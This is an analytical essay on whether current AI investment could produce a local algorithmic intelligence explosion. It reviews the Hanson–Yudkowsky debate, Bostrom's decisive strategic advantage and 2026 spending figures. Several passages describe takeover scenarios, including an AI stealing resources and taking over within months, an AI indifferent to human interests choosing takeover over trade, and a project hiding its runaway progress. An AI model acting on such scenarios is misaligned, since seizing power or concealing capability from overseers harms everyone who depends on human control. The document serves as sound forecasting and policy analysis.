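# Investment in technologies that could enable a local intelligence explosion, and its risks

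## What a local algorithmic intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, so progress keeps speeding up. The process is algorithmic if the gains come from better software and training data, with little or no new hardware. It is local if it happens inside one organisation that starts with only a small part of the world's resources.

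Several companies, in more than one country, now train highly capable AI. Many people expect this to continue, but a local explosion could end it. Whether current investment in AI makes that likely depends on four claims: that the money pays for AI that can do AI research, that this research could keep accelerating on existing hardware, that other developers could not catch up in time, and that more money helps the leader more than it helps everyone else. Any of these could be false even if the others are true.

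### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though nobody did. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage containing this prediction at length.

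Good left implicit that the design step has to repeat, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes this explicit. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

Good's argument probably doesn't need a machine as capable as the one he starts with. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that an AI could be very good at computer science, and so at building AI, while still being poor at charming people. Good's word "unquestionably" is a bigger problem. For the improvements to add up to an explosion, each gain in ability has to produce a comparable gain in the next system, an assumption the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Good's definition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the second AI is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second,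 the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Then every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

### How AI progress is made

A modern AI model is a program with a vast number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by running training data through the program on specialised chips. The computing power this takes is called compute. Developers can get a better model by using more or better chips, better algorithms or better data, and researchers have to work out which changes to the algorithms and data are worth making.

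Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate the yearly growth from three of these sources in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*. Compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times each year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about three times. Together, these multiply to a little over elevenfold growth a year, which they round down to ten. They stress that every factor is uncertain. In a purely algorithmic explosion, compute per dollar and hardware spending stay constant, so all the growth has to come from more efficient algorithms.

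Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Say a developer needs 900 units of compute this year to train a model that passes some test. If efficiency triples each year, the developer will need only 300 units to pass the same test next year and 100 the year after. Or, in that second year, the developer could still use 900 units and train a model that would have needed 8,100 with the original methods.

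*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates it collects range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. The estimates vary partly because researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, and partly because some improvements seem to help only in very large training runs.

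Compute itself has three uses, and they are easy to run together:

- **Training compute** goes into the final run that produces the finished model.
- **Experimental compute** goes into trying out ideas beforehand, most of which never reach a product.
- **Inference compute** runs finished models, whether for customers or for the company's own research.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the experiments, although they take most of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that under a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its compatriot MiniMax. (Three companies is a small sample, and the remainder includes things like generating synthetic data as well as experiments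 proper.)

Inference is the other large use of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving its products. For Anthropic, another leading developer, it puts 2025 research compute at about $4.1 billion and inference at about $2.7 billion.

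Even with no new hardware, a company could give its researchers, human or artificial, more chips if it stopped serving customers. A milder reallocation is already under way within research budgets. OpenAI reported in July 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note, that the share of its research compute running AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Improvement, acceleration and explosion

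Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. The strictest covers only AI development that involves no human work. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing nearly all the research to AI doing all of it, and includes gains that soon fizzle out. This definition is the most useful because it leaves open what the process leads to. Recursive self-improvement in this sense has already begun, since AI writes code for new AI systems.

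Cunningham and colleagues keep apart three further ideas that the debate often merges:

- AI research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers make, at equal cost. Companies might still employ the humans, because of regulation or because they are slow to change.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems suffice to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute.
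- An *intelligence explosion*, strictly speaking, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Algorithmic progress can slow down even at a company where AI does all the research. Suppose the company has a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. The first doubling takes 12 months, but ideas get harder to find, so each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before. The second doubling then takes 18 months and the third takes 27, because the research required triples each time while the company's capacity to do it only doubles.

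If instead each doubling takes only one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Progress accelerates in this example only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, which is equivalent to returns to research exceeding one. As Ord remarks, probably nobody in the field believes that infinitely many doublings would actually happen. The claim is that the curve might fit over a very large range of ability before some limit flattens it. In practice, then, people use "intelligence explosion" to mean a self-sustaining acceleration that goes a long way.

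Bottlenecks are a second reason. A thousand automated AI researchers sharing the same chips for their experiments may get little more done than a hundred. Particular improvements also have limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model's calculations. If that code is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. They call an acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt.

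Full automation isn't necessary either. Progress would still accelerate with a fixed team of humans if AI raised the team's output steeply enough.

A company whose algorithmic efficiency explodes can run enormous numbers of AI workers, but each worker is not necessarily smarter than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI workers could also work on making smarter AI.

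### What makes it local

The word "local" comes from the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea who argued the question in a book-length debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson describes the scenario in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, a single AI system and a small supporting team begin with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". They find one big innovation in AI software architecture, which quickly leads them to several more. The system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at improving itself, and it takes over within days to months. Hanson likens this to a comic-book plot.

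Critics do not always describe a view as its defenders would, and this description combines several claims. The scenario is "local" because it begins with one organisation, or a few working as one, with a small part of the world's resources. The speed, the secrecy and the reliance on software are further claims. Yudkowsky, who leans towards the local view, likewise contrasts an "extremely local" scenario with an "extremely global" one and warns that the features of each might not occur together.

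Speed is the property most clearly distinct from locality. In one of Hanson's models, machine labour makes the world economy double within months, so growth is very fast but entirely global. Yudkowsky gives early humans as an example of a local runaway that was slow. Over millions of years, they pulled further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

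The speed of a feedback process depends partly on how long each cycle takes. In 1942, the output of the first human-made nuclear reactor doubled every two minutes because a few of its neutrons arrived late. Yudkowsky notes that it would have doubled every tenth of a second if the same rate of multiplication had not relied on those late neutrons. For AI, each cycle includes experiments and training runs, which is why, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people now find an overnight explosion plausible, although one lasting months remains a serious possibility.

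Secrecy helps keep an explosion local, but so could other factors. Rivals might learn of a method but lack the chips to use it, or their systems might be too different for the improvement to work on them. Secrecy alone is also not enough, since ten companies could each guard their methods and all speed up at the same pace.

If a company's better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips, and those chips make its AI better still, the feedback loop runs through hardware and is not purely algorithmic. Cunningham and colleagues think it is self-evident that such loops are already running. If researchers publish their algorithms and everyone adopts them, the gains are purely algorithmic but not local.

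### Four cases

In Hanson's scenario, a start-up of twenty people sets off a runaway improvement on rented chips. This explosion is local by any standard. It stays local even if the start-up later rents or steals much more hardware, because the definition concerns resources at the start. However, it is then no longer purely algorithmic.

*A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips* is harder to classify as local. The process is still confined to one organisation, but a tenth may not count as a "small part". It is also unclear whether having chips means owning them or using them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very little of it, while Google owns far more than its AI laboratory uses. The computing power an organisation can direct towards research seems the better measure.

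The ambiguity matters because much of the scenario's implausibility comes from the word "tiny". If research output is, crudely, proportional to chips times efficiency, a team with one hundred-thousandth of the world's chips would need to be about 100,000 times as efficient as everyone else to out-research them combined. A company with a tenth of the chips would need to be just over nine times as efficient. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, would take about two years to produce the company's advantage and more than ten to produce the small team's, if the rest of the world stood still (which it would not). The company's case is therefore local in a weaker sense than Hanson's, and his doubts about tiny teams don't automatically apply to it.

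*A national project* may or may not count as local. If a government pools its companies' chips and researchers under one direction, they count as a few organisations working as one. The result would be local if the country had a middling share of the world's chips, but not if it had a large share, even though the consequences for every other country might be just as severe. If the government only subsidises several firms that go on competing, they do not count as a single organisation.

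An intelligence explosion is not local if all the firms in an industry speed up together, even if it is fast and adds little hardware, because the firms could remain roughly equal. This holds only if they speed up at nearly the same time. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a firm three months behind the leader lacks what used to be two and a half years of progress. For this reason, Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. An acceleration that starts across a whole industry could therefore become local to one firm.

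## Why advances were expected to stay widely distributed

Wide distribution means that many independent developers hold AI of roughly equal ability, so none of them can dominate the rest. People who expect this to last seldom argue for it, probably because most technologies have spread this way. Robin Hanson did argue for it, chiefly against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts they exchanged, mostly from late 2008. ("Foom" means a sudden runaway improvement.) Early in the debate, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

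### UberTool and Engelbart

In his opening post, "Fund UberTool?", Hanson asks readers to imagine they are venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it wants millions of dollars to fund many rounds of this improvement. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

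Tools that improve other tools are common. Hanson says that bursts of mutual improvement also happen but usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool is in effect promising to produce a fourth and keep it private.

In a later post, "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson argues that being able to write down a model in which growth explodes is little evidence that it will. He is answering the argument that the prize is so large that even a tiny chance of winning it could justify the investment. He imagines a firm that has studied many models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, demand grows either much slower than the interest rate, and the investor loses a million dollars, or much faster, and the investor makes billions. The firm argues that even a 0.1% chance of fast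 growth makes it a great investment. (If the profit were $5 billion, that chance would be worth $5 million.) Hanson objects that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, while new ventures almost always have a coherent story about why theirs will. Yudkowsky replied that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, did grow this way, so no universal law forbids it.

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing, hypertext and more. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another, and he had a skilled team working on this for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The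 tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have changed much, since useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but for a different reason. Engelbart's tools sped up typing and editing, while the hard part of invention happened in people's heads. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was typing and editing, a hoped-for 20% improvement would have been only 2%. His team also relied mostly on progress made by others. If a group makes 1% of the progress it depends on and becomes 50% better at making it, its total progress speeds up by only 0.5%.

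Yudkowsky says that if Engelbart's tool were itself a mind, and could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work, "it would be a different story". So whether a modern AI company resembles Engelbart's laboratory depends on how much of AI research its own systems can do, and on how much of the progress it uses comes from its own work.

### Hanson's reasons and Yudkowsky's replies

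Hanson expects no runaway leader mainly because he thinks most innovations are small. He lists "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many minor ones, among the factors that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. If AI design isn't lumpy, no single discovery can put a team far in front.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is the human brain. It is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and most of its architecture seems to be the same, but humans have a technological civilisation and chimpanzees don't. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky adds that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Improvements in brains therefore don't seem to have become drastically harder to find as brains got better. (He calls this version of the argument "incredibly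 oversimplified".)

Hanson thought the factor of four was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reprints, he also offers another explanation of the human case, which is that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Sharing plausibly has a threshold, so a modest change in the brain could have been enough to cross it. On this reading, humans succeeded by copying one another, which spreads advances around. Both explanations fit the facts that the two men cite, so we can't tell from the human brain how lumpy AI design is.

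Yudkowsky also thought that scientists spend so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting this flaw in human thinking alone could speed up the thinking part of research a thousandfold. Hanson answered that people can spot a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, as he can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

#### Trade and copying

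Firms also depend on one another. They buy from suppliers, who share in their gains, and they learn from what competitors do. Shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Hanson thinks all this narrows a winner's lead, and that a firm that isolates itself to protect its secrets gives up the benefits of a worldwide division of labour. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but they stay far behind small connected groups, which also improve.

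Yudkowsky agreed with the list of factors but thought AI would be an exception, because AI systems were so different from each other. In 2008, almost every general AI project had its own architecture, and he doubted that such systems could exchange what they had learned, or even improvements to their code. Even two AIs running the same program might each form their own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, so that their thoughts were effectively in different languages. He expected an AI to find it much easier to rewrite its own code than to sell the change to a differently built system, so improvements would stay where they were made.

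He also doubted that a leader would want to trade, because an AI indifferent to human interests would take over if doing so gained it 1,000 units of whatever it values and trading gained it only 10. Hanson worried that this way of thinking creates the danger it describes, since a group that believes its rivals seek total victory has reason to stop sharing.

Yudkowsky then distinguished three ways a technology might progress. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody dominates even if nobody shares their advances. It might be steeper, so that one participant compounds its lead and pulls ahead if participants keep their advances secret, but not if they share them. Or it might contain cliffs, where one more discovery could let somebody take over even if earlier advances had been shared. He put AI in the last group. But wide distribution could also break down in the second case if companies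 stopped sharing.

#### Content and architecture

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson thought that most of a mind's ability lies in its vast knowledge and many particular skills, and that its overall design matters less. He compared brains to cities, ecosystems and economies, which function because many of their details work well, and said that 60 years of AI research had shown high-level architecture to make only a modest difference. If he is right, a small team with a brilliant design still lacks nearly everything it needs and has to get it from the rest of the world.

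Yudkowsky held that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, rather than existing knowledge of them, and that this ability comes mostly from architecture and a few deep insights. He thought a well-designed mind would need far less data and computation than people assume, and that a small group of programmers, and later online text, could supply the data.

#### The record of past growth

Hanson's last reason is based on what he counts as the three great jumps in growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage than the first humans had over other primates, because other people could imitate them. He expected the next jump to be worldwide too, unless the barriers to sharing turned out to be more like the genetic barrier between humans and chimpanzees than like those in farming and industry.

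According to Yudkowsky, this record is a poor guide because human brains stayed the same throughout it. People reinvested the gains from agriculture and science in many things, but never in larger or faster brains. An AI could. Yudkowsky therefore makes everything depend on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", that is, on how much further improvement each improvement in thinking makes possible. He describes three cases using *k*, the number that tells nuclear engineers how many new neutrons each neutron leads to:

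- If *k* is below one, each gain produces a smaller one and progress fizzles out.
- If *k* is barely above one, growth is exponential and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hasn't confirmed it.
- If *k* is well above one and each round is quick, the first system to get there improves enormously before anyone can build new chip factories.

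This is a good reply to the claim that growth can't suddenly speed up, but it does little to show who would get the growth. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on the barriers to sharing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their rhetoric suggests. Hanson understood the claim to be that an AI could grow by about twenty orders of magnitude in a week or so, which he thought absurd. Yudkowsky said that a week didn't sound right. He imagined that it would take some years of work to reach the critical point, and that the AI would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology. He said his argument would hold just as well if the runaway took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping it secret for two years would be difficult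 but "hardly unheard-of".

### Bostrom's decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the idea that a single project could win. He describes a "crossover" point, after which an AI system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work on it, and progress speeds up. Whether one project wins then depends on how long the rise in capability takes compared with the gap between projects. Nations that built nuclear weapons or long-range rockets often did so years apart. If the rise takes months and the next project is two years behind, the first will finish before the second reaches the crossover. The first project might then have a lead large enough to dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

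Hanson objected that Bostrom had mostly assumed, rather than argued, that one project could overtake the world. To do so, the project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else is also trying to innovate. Better software may well help a project write still better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much, the project doesn't get ahead. Isolation makes it harder for others to build on the project's advances, but it also cuts the project off from revenue and other people's work. Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it alone.

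This is a good argument against a small project conquering the world in weeks, but a weaker one for wide distribution, because a leader could end wide distribution without outdoing the rest of the world combined. It would only have to get far enough ahead of each other developer that none could compete with it. A company that does a fifth of the world's AI research could manage this if the other four fifths were split among twenty rivals who couldn't use each other's results. It would be much harder if the rivals pooled their results. So Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on his claim that advances leak.

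### How the predictions have turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, compares the two men's predictions with what happened and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall. The author admits to skimming parts of the roughly 700 pages and may have missed some predictions, but the main ones are easy to check.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Whom events favour |
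|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer emulations of human brains? | Probably | Probably not | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements carry over from one project to another? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
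| Which matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |

Most developers now use the same type of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech alike. Researchers also routinely reuse parts of one network in another, and they can sometimes merge two related models by averaging their parameters. These practices have mostly removed the barrier to sharing that Yudkowsky expected would keep improvements local.

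Advances may still not spread. A common architecture lets a rival use a technique once it knows it, but companies can keep their techniques secret. The barrier Yudkowsky described was technical incompatibility between AI systems, whereas the barriers today are secrecy and the cost of chips.

The evidence on computing power also supports both sides. The retrospective dates the deep-learning boom to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that its creators could make much larger by running it on graphics chips. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in machine-learning training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as capable as a human's. Nobody has refuted that as a claim about the best possible design, but nobody reached today's AI with so little compute. The need for so much compute hinders a lone genius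 but not a company with billions of dollars. Hanson's own list of conditions that increase a winner's lead includes unequal resources among competitors and past wins that help fund the next one.

Yudkowsky also predicted that an AI able to do a job like biology research would have to be able to learn many others. He understood Hanson to expect many specialised AIs, each good at a few jobs and only collectively able to do what a person can, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson. Today's leading models are general, as Yudkowsky expected, and the same model writes code, reads papers and does mathematics. One developer can therefore own a system that helps with many steps of AI research, without having to buy each skill from a different firm.

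### A plural explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all affiliated with Google, restate Hanson's side of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They say that the picture of a single mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. On their account, every earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit that could think better than its members. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, and language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do what no individual in them understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't have to understand what the accounts did for the economy.

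Evans and colleagues conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and AI agents. They base this on earlier experiments that two of the three ran with other colleagues on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced something like a debate between different points of view, and their better performance did not come merely from thinking for longer. Strengthening this conversational pattern improved their accuracy, and training that rewarded only correct answers also made models more conversational. Evans and colleagues think that policies against a "monolithic singularity" are aimed at a technology that may never exist.

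They may be right about how the next advances will work, but a society of AI agents can belong to one owner. The debates they studied took place inside single models, and a company could run a million cooperating agents in its own data centres, with a hierarchy and a division of labour, without sharing any of their discoveries. By their own account, a corporation of many people can act as one. An intelligence explosion inside such a company would still be local, even though the company would be plural in their sense.

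### Where the money comes in

The main participants in the 2008 debate treated investment mostly as something a sceptic would withhold. James Miller, in a guest post, instead expected heavy investment. He imagined a group with $300 million to spend on building the first human-level AI. By renting computers at off-peak times rather than buying one, it could use about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. He thought governments would put trillions of dollars into the race once everyone could see that cheap AI workers were coming.

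J. Storrs Hall, another writer on AI, proposed a slower feedback loop in a comment on the extract Muehlhauser posted. Once AI begins to work, it attracts money and talent, which produce faster results and attract more money. He compared this to aviation, which had almost no funding before 1910 but had scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. Hall agreed with Hanson that a sudden runaway was unlikely, and the loop he described can operate across a whole industry without favouring any one firm.

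### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on wide distribution can now be put without a lone genius, a week-long takeoff or a project that outdoes the entire world:

1. Large sums now pay for the automation of AI research.
2. The resulting technology can do a growing share of that research.
3. This can speed up algorithmic progress on hardware the developer already has.
4. The gains reach others more slowly than they accumulate inside.
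5. More money widens the leader's advantage.

Therefore, wide distribution cannot be assumed.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. If nobody were paying to automate AI research, a local explosion might still be possible in theory, but investment would be no reason to expect one. If the investment produced only good products for customers, or tools that helped with a small part of research, the developers, like Engelbart, would make large gains on only a small fraction of the work.

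Suppose AI could do most of the research, but its ideas were worthless without new chips to test them on. Progress would then depend on how fast factories could make chips, which rivals could order too. Or suppose a company sped up research on its existing chips, fitting a year's normal progress into three months, but its methods reached everyone else within a week. Those methods would then put it at most about a month of normal progress ahead.

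Finally, investors might put their next $10 billion into the leader's rivals. If the rivals could use it to hire the leader's researchers and start the same process, more investment would close the gap, even though the first four premises were true.

The argument is fragile because it needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. But the argument concludes only that wide distribution is not a safe assumption, and a one-in-three chance of losing it would be enough to show that. Even if a premise were false, a government could still end wide distribution by seizing its country's AI companies, without an intelligence explosion.

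## How much money is invested, and what it pays for

Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested about $207 billion in data centres, chips and other equipment, or more than $2 billion a day. Much of this was for things that have little to do with AI research, such as answering customers' questions, ranking advertisements and, in Amazon's case, robots and satellites. Developers publish very little about what they spend on automating AI research, so any figure has to be an estimate.

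Investment figures are easy to misread. A company can revise its spending plans, but a contract obliges it to pay. A start-up may take years to spend the money it raises. Its valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, and it never receives most of that amount in cash.

### Data centres and chips

Amazon plans the most capital spending, which is money spent on buildings and equipment that last for years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company still expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call, reports that the company spent $75.9 billion of the 2026 total in the third quarter and that management expects a significant increase in 2027.

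In July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned 2026 spending to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Alphabet увеличит расходы на ИИ до $205 млрд*. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet kept to that plan in October and that its chief financial officer said spending would rise significantly in 2027. Microsoft now expects to spend about $170 billion in the calendar year, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). Meta (2026) expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion. It is still working out its 2027 budget but intends to keep "investing aggressively".

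| Company | Plan for 2026 | Spent July–September 2026 | Guidance for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $75.9 billion | Significant increase |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Just over $51 billion | Significant increase |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $45.2 billion | No figure |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | No figure |
| Total | $720–740 billion | About $207 billion | |

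(The totals are simple sums, and the companies don't all define capital spending in the same way. Meta, for instance, includes some lease payments.)

A company's spending can differ from its plan, as Microsoft's has in 2026. In July it forecast $175 billion for the year. By the end of September it had spent $118.1 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and third-quarter spending was almost $5 billion below its projection. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies and said its underlying plans hadn't changed. To reach its new, lower forecast of about $170 billion, it has to spend about $52 billion in the fourth quarter.

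Forecasts for 2027 are much higher. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Her 2026 figure exceeds the sum of the four companies' plans, so it presumably covers other companies too. Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion for 2027, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian outlet LaC News24. The two forecasts are close, but analysts read the same company statements, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

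Growth in spending also overstates how fast computing power is growing. The Chinese journalist 陆 (2026) notes in *微软最新财报出炉* that Microsoft's spending includes higher prices for memory and storage. If servers cost 20% more than last year, a company that spends 50% more on them gets only 25% more servers.

#### Contracts with AI developers

Some frontier developers rent most of their computing power from these same companies. According to the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic must pay Microsoft, one of its suppliers, at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computers. That averages about $7 billion a year, roughly what Epoch AI estimated Anthropic spent on research compute and inference combined in 2025.

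Contracts like this make the spending plans more credible, since customers have already promised to pay for part of what the cloud companies are building. At the end of September, Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion of signed orders that it had not yet fulfilled. But adding Anthropic's $44.9 billion to Microsoft's capital spending would count many of the same chips twice, because Anthropic's payments cover the cost of chips that Microsoft buys. The big companies also rent from one another. Amazon (2026) lists OpenAI and Meta among those that signed new cloud agreements with it, and Alphabet expects its use of other companies' data centres to reduce its profit margins.

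### Countries and public programmes

The $720–740 billion all comes from four American companies. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon's planned spending for 2026 is about 12 times the yearly average under Alibaba's plan. This suggests that the largest American companies are spending much more than their Chinese counterparts, but it doesn't show China's share of the world total, because Alibaba later said it would exceed its plan and other Chinese companies are spending too.

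Companies in one country can use chips owned by companies in another. American companies build data centres abroad and rent them to foreign customers. American export rules forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but, as LaC News24 points out, don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on hardware that counts as American capital spending.

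Public programmes are much smaller, and most of them pay for chip factories or general computing facilities. The table compares some of the largest with the four companies' third-quarter spending of about $2.25 billion a day. Governments announced the public sums between 2022 and 2025, usually to cover several years, and later budgets may have changed them.

| Programme | Announced sum | Equivalent spending by the four companies |
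|---|---|---|
| United States: semiconductor funding in the CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | $52.7 billion | 23 days |
| China: third phase of the national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion | 21 days |
| European Union: fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres (2025) | €20 billion, about $21 billion | 9 days |
| China: national fund for the AI industry (2025) | 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion | 4 days |

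Some larger sums in the news are mostly private money. The European fund is part of InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. The European Commission hoped private investors would supply about €150 billion of that. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House in January 2025, but it isn't a government programme.

Public and private investment are harder to separate in the Gulf states, because their governments invest through state-owned funds and companies. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, was one of the first backers of Stargate. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025. When such a fund invests in an American project, its money comes from a government but is also part of the project's private total, so adding Gulf funding to American funding would again count some of it twice.

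None of these programmes mainly aims to automate AI research. The closest is probably the US government's Genesis Mission. The executive order that launched it in November 2025 told the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research in general. Governments could change their priorities quickly, but so far the case for the first premise depends almost entirely on private investment.

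### What developers spend on research

Alphabet has published one of the few recent figures. In the third quarter of 2026, it reported an operating loss of $7.66 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", a category for costs it doesn't assign to a particular business. According to The Business Times, Alphabet said the loss mainly reflected AI research and development. At that rate, the loss would be about $31 billion a year. This is only a rough measure of Alphabet's spending on AI research, because the category includes some general corporate costs and leaves out research done within particular products.

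For OpenAI and Anthropic, the best figures are still Epoch AI's estimates of research compute, which leave out salaries and purchased data.

Most research compute goes to experiments, which are expensive because testing a single idea can take many training runs. Say a researcher thinks that a different mixture of training data will make a model better at mathematics. She trains one small model on the old mixture and another on the new one, and compares them. If the new mixture does better, she repeats the test with larger models, because many improvements disappear at a larger scale. She then has to check that the new mixture works alongside everyone else's improvements before it goes into the final training run.

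In a hypothetical budget, a company's final run costs $100 million. Before it, the company tries 300 ideas at a hundredth of that scale, for $1 million each, and tests the best 20 again at a tenth of the scale, for $10 million each. The experiments cost $500 million, so the final run is a sixth of the total. That share is within the range Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. The share was larger at the two Chinese companies than at OpenAI, perhaps because they can learn from what others have tried and so need fewer experiments, though with three companies this is only a guess.

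The rest of the research budget pays for things like artificial training data, tests of finished models, failed training runs, and models the company never releases. A growing share of it pays for running AI systems that help the researchers.

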